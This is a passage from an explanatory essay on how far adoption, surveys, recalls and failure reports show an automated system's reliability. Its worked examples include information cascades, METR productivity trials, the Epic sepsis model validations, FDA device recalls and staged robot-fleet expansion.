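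The fourth hospital knows that the third would have adopted anyway, so it learns nothing from the third's choice. It has the same evidence as the third and makes the same decision, and so does every hospital after it.

If the first two hospitals both refuse, the same reasoning leads every later hospital to refuse. If they disagree, the third is in the same position as the first, and the process starts again. Each pair has a 21% chance of disagreeing, so the chance that no cascade has begun after ten hospitals is about 0.04%.

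Suppose the program is in fact bad. The first two hospitals both adopt it with probability 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.195, and both refuse it with probability 0.7 × 0.85, or 0.595. Otherwise they start again. So

chance of a wrong cascade = 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 25%

This figure hardly changes after the first few hospitals. Hospitals as a group settle on adoption 75% of the time if the program is good and 25% of the time if it is bad, a likelihood ratio of about 3, compared with 2.3 for one hospital's private signal. Unanimous adoption by three hundred hospitals may therefore be only slightly better evidence than one demonstration.

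The hospitals had the information between them, but they lost it by watching only each other's choices. If 100 of them had compared their signals and followed the majority's signal, they would have been wrong less than once in 50,000 times.

### Which assumptions matter

Breaking ties with a coin flip makes the crowd somewhat less accurate than it could be. If a hospital in a tie followed its own signal instead, two adoptions in a row would have a ratio of 5.4 and the crowd would be wrong about 16% of the time. The crowd would still stop learning at the same point.

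Differences in expertise can make widespread adoption weaker evidence. Suppose the first hospital's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second hospital then copies the first instead of tossing a coin when their signals conflict, because the first hospital's signal is better. Everyone else copies too, so all the adoptions together provide only as much evidence as one signal, with a ratio of 2.4. If the first hospital is right only 69% of the time, the second follows its own signal, and two adoptions in a row have a ratio of 5.2. Later hospitals are therefore better off when the first is slightly less expert. Bikhchandani and colleagues think it plausible that the best-informed people tend to decide first, and in that case a famous early customer may be the only one whose choice provides much evidence. An expert who decides late can do more good, because they can be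 confident enough to go against the crowd.

People in the model also see only a yes or a no from others. If choices came in degrees that others could see, a doubtful hospital might buy the program for one clinic and an enthusiastic one for ten. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Lee showing that with a continuous range of choices, behaviour generally converges on the right one. Banerjee's model has a continuous range but still produces mistaken herds, because only the exactly right choice earns a payoff.

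For automated systems, the most important assumption is that nobody learns how well the system worked for early adopters. A hospital that uses the program for a year ought to know more about it than it did after the demonstration, but in the basic model the hospital either learns nothing from that year or doesn't share what it learns.

### How results break a cascade

A cascade is fragile because it rests on the first few choices, no matter how many hospitals have joined since. Suppose an unfavourable public report appears, and such reports are right only 57% of the time. The odds in favour of the program fall from 3.05 to 2.30, just low enough for a hospital with an unfavourable signal of its own to refuse. Hospitals then begin to use their own information again.

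Results from actual use can be much stronger evidence than adoption alone. Suppose a good program misses 10% of cancers and a bad one misses 20%, and one of the adopters publishes a trial in which the program missed 12 cancers out of 60. That result is about 14 times as probable if the program is bad. It outweighs the evidence from the other 299 hospitals' adoptions. When the two are combined, the odds are nearly 5 to 1 that the program is bad, and even a hospital with a favourable signal should now refuse it.

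Occasional public information can make a crowd much more likely to settle on a good option. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect when private and public signals are each right 75% of the time. Without public signals, the crowd has settled on a good option by the thousandth person 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and to 98% with ten.

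A weak public signal that appears before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it influences the first choices, and later people learn less from them. Once a cascade has begun, such a signal doesn't do this harm, because further choices would have revealed nothing anyway.

The paper describes a New Mexico village with 84 maize growers, where a new hybrid seed yielded three times as much as the old one. The share of growers using it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers thought the hybrid tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer this only as a possible example of a cascade that reversed. Whether or not it was one, a farmer from the next valley who counted adopters in 1947 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the hybrid, because the growers could measure its yield at the first harvest but took longer to agree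 about its taste.

A cascade can also delay the adoption of something good. Iowa farmers in the 1930s took an average of nine years to adopt hybrid corn after first hearing of it, and the reason they gave most often for adopting it was that their neighbours had. Low adoption of an automated system may mean only that the first few buyers happened to see poor results.

Real adoption is often harder to reverse than the model suggests, because people have other reasons to do the same thing. Bikhchandani and colleagues list penalties for standing out, a preference for conformity, and benefits that grow with the number of users. The last is often a good reason to buy. A hospital may choose the same program as neighbouring hospitals because doctors who move between them already know how to use it. Unlike a cascade, this reason gets stronger with every new adopter, but it has no bearing on how many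 cancers the program misses.

### Counting experts

Philosophers have debated a similar question about experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how someone with no knowledge of a subject can choose between two specialists who disagree. One obvious method is to count how many other specialists agree with each.

Goldman's objection is that agreement may carry no information. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their number is irrelevant. A rumour is no more credible from a fourth person than from the first if all four heard it from the same place. He made the point precisely with likelihood ratios. If X and Y both believe a claim, the weight of their agreement is

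(chance that X believes it if true / chance that X believes it if false) × (chance that Y agrees with X if true / chance that Y agrees with X if false)

A blind follower agrees with X every time, so the second ratio is 1/1 and Y's agreement adds no weight. The ratio is still 1 if Y copies X less regularly, for example by agreeing 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

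This does not require Y to work alone. Y can start from X's opinion, look for objections that X missed, and agree only if they fail. Suppose nine hospitals consider the program because a first hospital adopted it, but each makes its own brief check and adopts the program with probability 0.9 if it is reliable and 0.6 if it isn't. Each of these nine adoptions multiplies the odds that the program is reliable by 1.5. If the checks are separate, all ten adoptions together multiply the odds by about 77, compared with 1,024 for ten fully independent examinations and 2 for blind copying.

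John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that we should assume experts are independent unless we have evidence that they aren't, which would let us go back to counting them. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third party, even when neither has influenced the other. The same seems true of hospitals, since ten of them might never speak to each other and yet all rely on one study from the developer. If such a study has a 0.8 probability of favouring a reliable program and a 0.4 probability of favouring an unreliable one, the ten adoptions together provide only as much evidence as the study itself, a likelihood ratio of 2. A buyer who asks only whether the hospitals copied each other won't find out that they relied on the same study.

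The main reply to Goldman, which David Coady and Jennifer Lackey have made in different forms, is that even a follower who always agrees with a leader may have chosen that leader with some care, so the followers' loyalty is evidence about the leader. Suppose the first hospital is equally likely to be an excellent judge, which accepts 90% of reliable programs and 10% of unreliable ones, or a useless judge, which accepts 80% of both. It is then 1.9 times as likely to accept a reliable program as an unreliable one. If we learn that nine other hospitals have watched its purchases for years and copy them all, and this makes us 90% sure that it is an excellent judge, the ratio rises to 5.2.

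So the reply is correct, and blind followers can provide some evidence. But however many hospitals follow, they can't raise the ratio above 9, the value of an excellent judge's own choice. Their loyalty is also weak evidence unless they have seen how the leader's earlier purchases turned out, which would be a track record of the leader.

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can use them because a claim they can't judge when it is made may be easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. People who know no astronomy have good reason to believe an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right. Similarly, hospital managers who can't read an X-ray can find out a year or two later which patients had cancer.

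He also denied that a majority must outweigh a minority. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not tell a novice to believe the creationists, because he thinks they rely more on their leaders' opinions. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a system can likewise have reason to give three careful refusals more weight than 300 purchases that all trace back to one demonstration.

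### What adopters had to go on

Even if hospitals decide separately to adopt a program, their choices can't be better evidence of its reliability than what the hospitals knew. Some knew nothing about its reliability and chose it for its price or because it came bundled with other software. Many American hospitals, for example, bought a bundled sepsis-warning model from the supplier of their records system. In other organisations, the users had no choice because a manager ordered them to use the program.

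Careful adopters can also miss rare faults. A program with a fault that affects one film in 100,000 would pass the six-month trial of 20,000 films 82% of the time. If a hospital adopts the program because of a clean trial, its adoption favors the absence of that fault by a ratio of only 1/0.82, or about 1.2. Ten such hospitals have a combined ratio of 7.4, the same as a single clean trial of 200,000 films. The same ten adoptions could be overwhelming evidence against a fault that affects one film in 1,000. A buyer therefore has to ask which failures the earlier adopters could have seen.

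Endorsements from people with a stake in the product are weaker still. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by companies. If half the drugs were poor, a favourable company-sponsored report would be at most 1.1 times as likely for a good drug as for a poor one, while a favourable non-profit report could be up to 4.2 times as likely. Vendors choose which customers to offer as references, so a buyer should probably treat those customers' praise more like the company-sponsored reports.

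### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Adopters can also be wrong about what happened to them. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial by METR, an American research group that evaluates AI systems. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved 16 programmers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

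The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The 16 developers were experienced, were judging their own work on projects they knew well, and had timed themselves throughout. But they did each task only once, so when they used AI they had to guess how long the task would have taken without it. If someone had asked them whether the tools were worth adopting, they would have said that the tools saved about a fifth of the time.

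The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned that much of the effect might be specific to experts working on large projects with high standards, and that their results did not mean AI was unhelpful elsewhere. Participants also used tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and much stronger models have since replaced those.

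METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published results that, unlike those of the first trial, suggested AI saved time. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

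METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were often left out of the trial. More developers refused to take part than before, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some people. METR calls the result very weak evidence about the size of the improvement.

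Wide adoption had made the tools harder to test, because a trial needs people who will work without them. Surveying users is easier, but their answers need careful interpretation. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Respondents may have been using AI for extra tasks that were quick but not worth much.

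METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they remembered the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The enthusiasts of 2026 may still be right. The tools have improved a great deal, and the developers who refused to work without them may have good reason. But developers were also enthusiastic in early 2025, when the tools were slowing a group of experts down. If users feel faster whether or not they are, their enthusiasm has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is little evidence that the tools speed them up. This applies mainly to effects that users can't see directly, and not to obvious faults such as a crash every morning, which thousands of developers would certainly notice.

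### Using a tool without trusting it

Surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, show that rising adoption of a tool does not always mean growing confidence in it. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). Yet between 2024 and 2025, the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 72% to 60%, and the share with an unfavourable view rose from 6% to 20%. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) describes a common complaint that the tools write code that looks plausible and runs but still wastes the developer's time.

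Opinion has since recovered a little. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, found that 62% had a favourable view. It also reported that 87% had some trust in the output of AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, but most of that jump may come from a change in the question. The new version let people choose when they would trust the output, and the 87% includes those who trust it only for low-risk tasks.

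| Answer in 2026 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The respondents are not a random sample of developers. As Our World in Data points out, anyone can take part, and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Still, only a very large bias would turn 6.6% into a majority.

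Some of these people may also feel they have little choice. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) attributes the rush to learn AI skills to pressure to "get onboard or get left behind". It reports that 73% of those who use AI coding assistants or agents use them daily. Developers mostly use AI to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to find bugs (61%), while only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems.

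Their caution changes what their adoption can show. A developer who reads every line before accepting it has good reason to use a tool that is wrong one time in ten, if the mistakes are easy to spot. Like Tesla's supervised miles, adoption by thousands of such developers would be evidence that the tool works well when a person checks it, but little evidence of how well it would work unchecked.

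## How use by many becomes a record of failures

Even a hospital that buys a program only because others did runs its patients' films through it, and each film is a test that someone could score. But a failure enters the record only if staff notice it, trace it to the program and report it. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many films the program read.

### What a 10% reporting rate does

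Suppose staff notice 30 of the 60 failures. They trace 12 of those to the program, blame the radiologist or the scanner for the other 18, and report only six of the 12. Six reports in 6 million films would suggest one failure per million, a tenth of the true rate.

The usual confidence limits don't account for unreported failures. With six reported failures, the 95% upper limit is 11.8 failures, or one in about 507,000 films, and the true rate is five times higher than that. If 3,000 hospitals used the program instead of 300, there would be about 60 reports and the upper limit would fall to one in 800,000, even further from the true rate. The same problem affects a record with no reported failures. If only a tenth of failures reach the person counting, the 3/n rule becomes 30/n.

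Differences in reporting can also reverse a comparison, since a vendor that makes failures easy to report will tend to look worse than one that makes reporting hard. If a rival program failed twice as often but its users reported only 2% of its failures, it would have 120 failures over the same 6 million films and only two or three reports. A buyer who compared the reports would choose the worse program.

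Anyone who knows the reporting rate can correct for it, as Waymo does when it adds unreported crashes to the human benchmark. To estimate the rate for the X-ray program, radiologists could re-read every film at a few hospitals and check how many of the failures they found had already been reported. If they found 20 failures and staff had reported two, the estimate would be 10%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The six reports could then represent anywhere from 19 to nearly 500 failures.

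### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning program for years before a published study showed how often it failed. About one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise while it is developing. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released the program in 2018. It calculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

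Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), a team at the University of Michigan, published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. An external validation tests a system on data or at sites that the developer did not use to build it. The team reviewed the records of 27,697 adults who stayed in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the patients' 38,455 stays, or 7%.

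The model flagged 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases it caught) was 33%. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, so an alert roughly doubled the odds of sepsis (a likelihood ratio of 1.9). Only 7% of all patients had sepsis, so even among flagged patients the share was about 12%, and staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. Doctors were already treating many of those cases. Only 183 flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

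The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's figures were so much better. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by flagging patients whom doctors have already identified. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset differently. But hospitals buy a warning system to learn about patients their doctors have missed, so the Michigan definition is much closer to what they need to know.

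Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reported Epic's reply that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning a hospital should do first. Epic also said they had chosen a low threshold that would suit a rapid response team, while attending doctors and nurses would want a higher one, with fewer false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

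The study used a threshold within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts but missed even more than 67% of the cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which summarises performance across all thresholds. The 183 patients are a better point in Epic's favour, but whether finding them justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on what else the staff would have done with the time.

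Results elsewhere varied, and some were worse. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. The model's sensitivity was 14.7%, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

### Why so many adopters had not exposed the weakness

A miss rate of 67% doesn't take long to detect. A hospital that reviewed just 100 sepsis cases would have found that the model had flagged about 33 of them, and could have estimated its true sensitivity at between about 24% and 43%. Michigan alone had 2,552 cases in less than eleven months. The hospitals that adopted the model had far more cases than they needed, but few of them counted how many it missed.

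One reason is that a missed case doesn't look like a software failure. The patient gets worse, a doctor diagnoses sepsis and starts treatment, and nobody on the ward has reason to check what the score was an hour earlier. A false alarm can pass for reasonable caution, and an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics may look like a success. To find the misses, someone has to list every patient who had sepsis, including those without an alert, and look up their earlier scores, which takes an analyst and an agreed definition of sepsis.

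Judging whether an alert was right is also difficult, because the response to it can change the outcome that would have shown this. If an alert leads a nurse to start antibiotics early and the patient's organs never fail, the hospital's records may list the alert as a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem in a monitor that makes a driverless car brake, where a safe outcome doesn't show that the braking was necessary.

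The error can also make a system look more accurate than it is. A common research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if someone took a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, acknowledge that this may have inflated their results for Epic's revised model. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates at their sites had not changed after the model was installed. A silent trial avoids both errors because nobody sees the alerts.

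A hospital that found poor results could raise the threshold or switch the model off without telling anyone outside. Later buyers, some of them copying earlier ones, would not hear about the problem. Hospitals also had a reason to want a sepsis tool whether or not it worked well, because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them on their own patients.

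Even the publication of the Michigan study had a limited effect. In August 2025, four years later, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

### Testing the revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but no independent study had tested it across several health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested it at four health systems. Two silent evaluations followed within months. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston-area hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the general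 version, without local training, at three nearby hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system.

| Evaluation | Hospital visits or stays | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, Michigan | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Revised model, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Revised model, Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Revised model, Tufts | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

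The last column depends on the threshold, which differed between studies. The revised model caught 60% of cases in the four-system study, 62% at Tufts and 82% at Mass General Brigham, compared with 33% for the original at Michigan. The four systems also ran the original model silently on the same patients, and the revised one did better at every site and every threshold, though most of its alerts are still false.

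A hospital can't assume that another's settings will work for it. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases with no obvious sign of a problem.

The number of failures also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits. The first gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89 for the model, the second 3,881 cases and 0.85, and the third 2,366 cases and 0.94. Patients who were easy to classify also raised the model's overall AUC. About 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC under the first definition was 0.75, compared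 with 0.89 for all visits.

Tuttle and colleagues found that the unit of exposure mattered even more. Most studies give each patient one score. The Tufts team's version of this method uses the highest score from the eight hours before onset for a patient who develops sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore leaves out false alerts that a sepsis patient set off days earlier. When the researchers assessed predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. The per-patient figures are useful for deciding whom to put on a watch list, but the hourly figures are more realistic for a nurse who has to answer each alert.

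### Recalls of medical devices

Most of the evidence about a medical product after its release comes from manufacturers and regulators. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) studied the 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale by late 2024. The FDA had cleared nearly all of them through a route called 510(k), which requires a device to be similar to one already on the market but doesn't require prospective testing on people.

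Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. The manufacturers began 79 of the recalls (43%) within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices.

The researchers also estimated the time to each device's first recall, using a method that allows for different lengths of follow-up. About 3.4% had a recall in the first year, 3.1% over the next two years combined, and 1.7% over the two after that, so the early peak isn't just a result of many devices being new. Since a product usually has fewer users in its first year than later, recalls per use probably fell even more steeply. This suggests that many of the faults were present from the start and were common enough for a trial before release to have found some of them.

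Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, with an odds ratio of 2.8 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of validated devices were recalled, for example, this ratio would mean that about 10% of devices without reported validation were recalled. Among recalled devices, those without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing data and 2.0 for those tested prospectively. A later cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found that missing information on clinical performance studies was among the factors most strongly linked to a higher risk of recall.

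Recalls are still a poor substitute for failure rates, because recall counts don't account for how much each device is used. Suppose two devices each fail once in 100,000 scans, but one reads 10 million scans a year and the other reads 10,000. The first would fail 100 times a year and the second once in ten years, so the first is much more likely to be recalled. This may help explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly, but their devices may also have more users.

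The link with missing validation is open to the same doubt. The researchers adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but they had no data on how much hospitals used each device. They also left out software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls, so a company that fixed a fault this way would appear to have had none.

### Crash reports and device reports

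Before a manufacturer can recall a product, someone usually has to tell it about a failure. The American schemes for reporting crashes of automated vehicles and harm from medical devices handle this step very differently.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, requires the companies it names to report a qualifying crash if the vehicle's automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not the system caused the crash. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, so a company can't wait for proof. It has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or any vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For driverless systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. Failure to report can cost $27,874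 per violation per day.

Companies report less serious driverless crashes monthly. Since 2025, they have been able to leave out those with less than $1,000 of damage, unless the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something. This mainly removes small bumps in which another driver hit the automated car. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 could therefore reflect the new rule rather than safer driving.

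The order works best for robotaxis, whose operators know almost at once when a car has hit something. Systems that assist a driver are mostly in privately owned cars, and a manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the owner reports it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers, simply because it knows about more of them. The current order still doesn't require companies to report mileage or the number of vehicles.

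Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would need these details to tell whether a record still applies after an update or a move to different roads. The current order lasts three years from April 2025. In May, Consumer Reports (2026) commented on NHTSA's proposal to extend and modify the data collection.

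For medical devices, the FDA collects reports in a database long known as MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. They normally have 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions that hurt nobody. Reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. The scheme covers only products that legally count as medical devices, which excludes some hospital software. Like the crash order, it doesn't record how much the products are used, and the FDA warns against calculating failure rates from it.

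A device report depends on someone suspecting the device. Suppose the X-ray program clears a film that shows a small tumour, the radiologist agrees, and another hospital finds the cancer 14 months later. Probably nobody will suspect the program, so nobody will file a report. By contrast, a robotaxi operator has to report a crash even if it is sure that its software worked correctly.

A rule like the one for crashes could work for the X-ray program. Hospitals would report every lung cancer diagnosed within, say, 18 months of a film that the program had passed, regardless of apparent fault. Many reports would involve tumours that nobody could have seen, like the many crash reports about cars hit while waiting at a red light. Reviewers could identify those later, but they would never see a case that went unreported. The software could also count the films it read, to measure exposure.

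### How a small fleet can justify a larger one

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how fast a developer can enlarge a fleet in a staged release while keeping the probability of an accident in the next stage acceptably low.

One of their examples concerns vehicles that do a limited job in a controlled place, such as self-driving trucks in a mine. A company runs five trucks for 24 months, or 120 truck-months, without an accident. Before the pilot, it was 92% confident that the trucks' control system had no fault that could ever cause one. The calculation shows that the company can run the next stage for 600 truck-months, five times the pilot's total, and be 95% confident that there will be no accident in that stage.

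To see why, let x be the chance that a faulty system would get through the pilot without an accident. Its chance of getting through the pilot and then five times as much operation again is x^6, so

chance of no accident in the next stage = (0.92 + 0.08 × x^6) / (0.92 + 0.08 × x)

The company doesn't know x, so it uses the value that gives the lowest answer, as in other forms of conservative Bayesian inference. A terrible system would almost certainly have had an accident in the pilot, and a nearly perfect one would probably survive the next stage too. The worst case is in between, at x = 0.69, where the formula gives 95%.

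Five trucks would take ten years to use up 600 truck-months. If the company instead adds ten trucks a month, running 15 in the first month, 25 in the second and 105 in the tenth, it will use them up in ten months. If those months pass without an accident, the record grows to 720 truck-months and supports another 3,600, which lasts 18 months even if the fleet keeps growing by ten trucks a month. A more cautious company could add only three trucks a month for the first year, and would always have at least 15 months of supported operation left.

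These results depend heavily on the initial 92%. A company that began with 82% confidence could justify only as much further operation as it had already completed, and one that began with 50% could justify only a fifth as much. To justify a hundred times as much, a company would need about 95% confidence before the pilot started, and the pilot would then add almost nothing. The method is useful for justifying moderate increases in operation, but someone still has to defend the starting figure.

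That may be possible for the mine trucks, if a simple and thoroughly checked safety system can stop them whenever an obstacle is ahead. It is much less plausible for a car that relies on machine learning in ordinary traffic. For such cars, Bishop and colleagues replace the belief that there are no faults with a belief that accidents are extremely rare, and apply the method only to early tests.

In their example, a developer is 80% confident that its cars have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the next stage will be free of accidents. Each stage can then be up to three times as long as all previous operation combined. The developer runs one car for a month, three the next month and nine the month after, a total of 13 car-months. It can then operate for another 39 car-months, or a little over four months with nine cars. If each car drives 10,000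 kilometres a month, this threefold approximation is good for about the first 100 car-months.

A single accident invalidates the argument, because it disproves the belief that the system had no faults. That is reasonable for mine trucks, which should never have an accident. But a large fleet of road cars will eventually have accidents even if it is safe enough. A car that meets a target of one accident per 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million. Bishop and colleagues say that their method can't yet distinguish an unsafe car from a safe one that had bad luck. The method also assumes that the software and operating conditions stay the same, or that any changes don't make the system less safe.

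The company must also hear about every accident. If it heard about only one in ten, the clean pilot would leave it about 93% confident in the next 600 truck-months, barely more than the 92% it started with. Accidents involving heavy trucks are hard to overlook, so underreporting may not matter much in a mine. For a program that misses cases of sepsis, the developer would have to arrange for missed cases to be counted before releasing it to the first hospital.

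## Whether a record justifies relying on a system nobody can inspect

A hospital could count every failure of its X-ray program and still not know why the program is usually right. The developer can print out every number in the software, but nobody can follow the millions of calculations behind one result and say what each contributes. The hospital therefore has to judge the program by outside evidence, such as test results and expert opinion. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is enough to justify relying on it.

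### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "essentially epistemically opaque" if human limits make it impossible for us to know everything about it that matters for judging its results. He had computer simulations in mind, which take far more steps than anyone could check.

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation that nobody can follow, if the simulation is reliable. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine had made it by luck.

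In Goldman's version, people don't have to know that the process is reliable. A hospital that chose a program for its price would be justified in believing its results if the program happened to be reliable. That is little help to a buyer trying to find out which programs are reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore also require scientists to have reasons for thinking their tests of the simulation are reliable. The hospital, for instance, can rely on its trial only if it can rely on the diagnoses it used to score the program. Those diagnoses may depend on biopsies, and the biopsies on a pathologist. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

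### Four sources of support

Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the software correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real world. The hospital's silent trial is a form of validation, and it produces a track record.

Robustness analysis, the second source, involves checking whether different models give the same answer. One research team simulated an influenza epidemic in Italy with two models, one representing individual people and their contacts and the other representing whole populations linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the population model put the share of people infected 5–10% higher. This suggests that the timing was not a quirk of either model. But the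 team gave both models the same starting conditions, so a mistake there would have affected both. Agreement between hospitals that all read the same study can mislead for the same reason.

The third source is a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations. In the paper, this mostly refers to the history of the techniques used to build the system, such as how well different ways of arranging a network have worked in earlier projects. A technique's past success is weaker evidence than the system's own record, and the paper warns that a method that worked in one field may fail in another.

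The last source is expert knowledge. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results fall within a believable range. Durán and Formanek call this knowledge "a rather weak source" on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic. They make an exception for climate science, where data for validation are scarce and experts' judgement has to count for more.

The list therefore includes both track records and other people's judgement, but the paper does not say how to combine them.

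### What an expert adds to the tests

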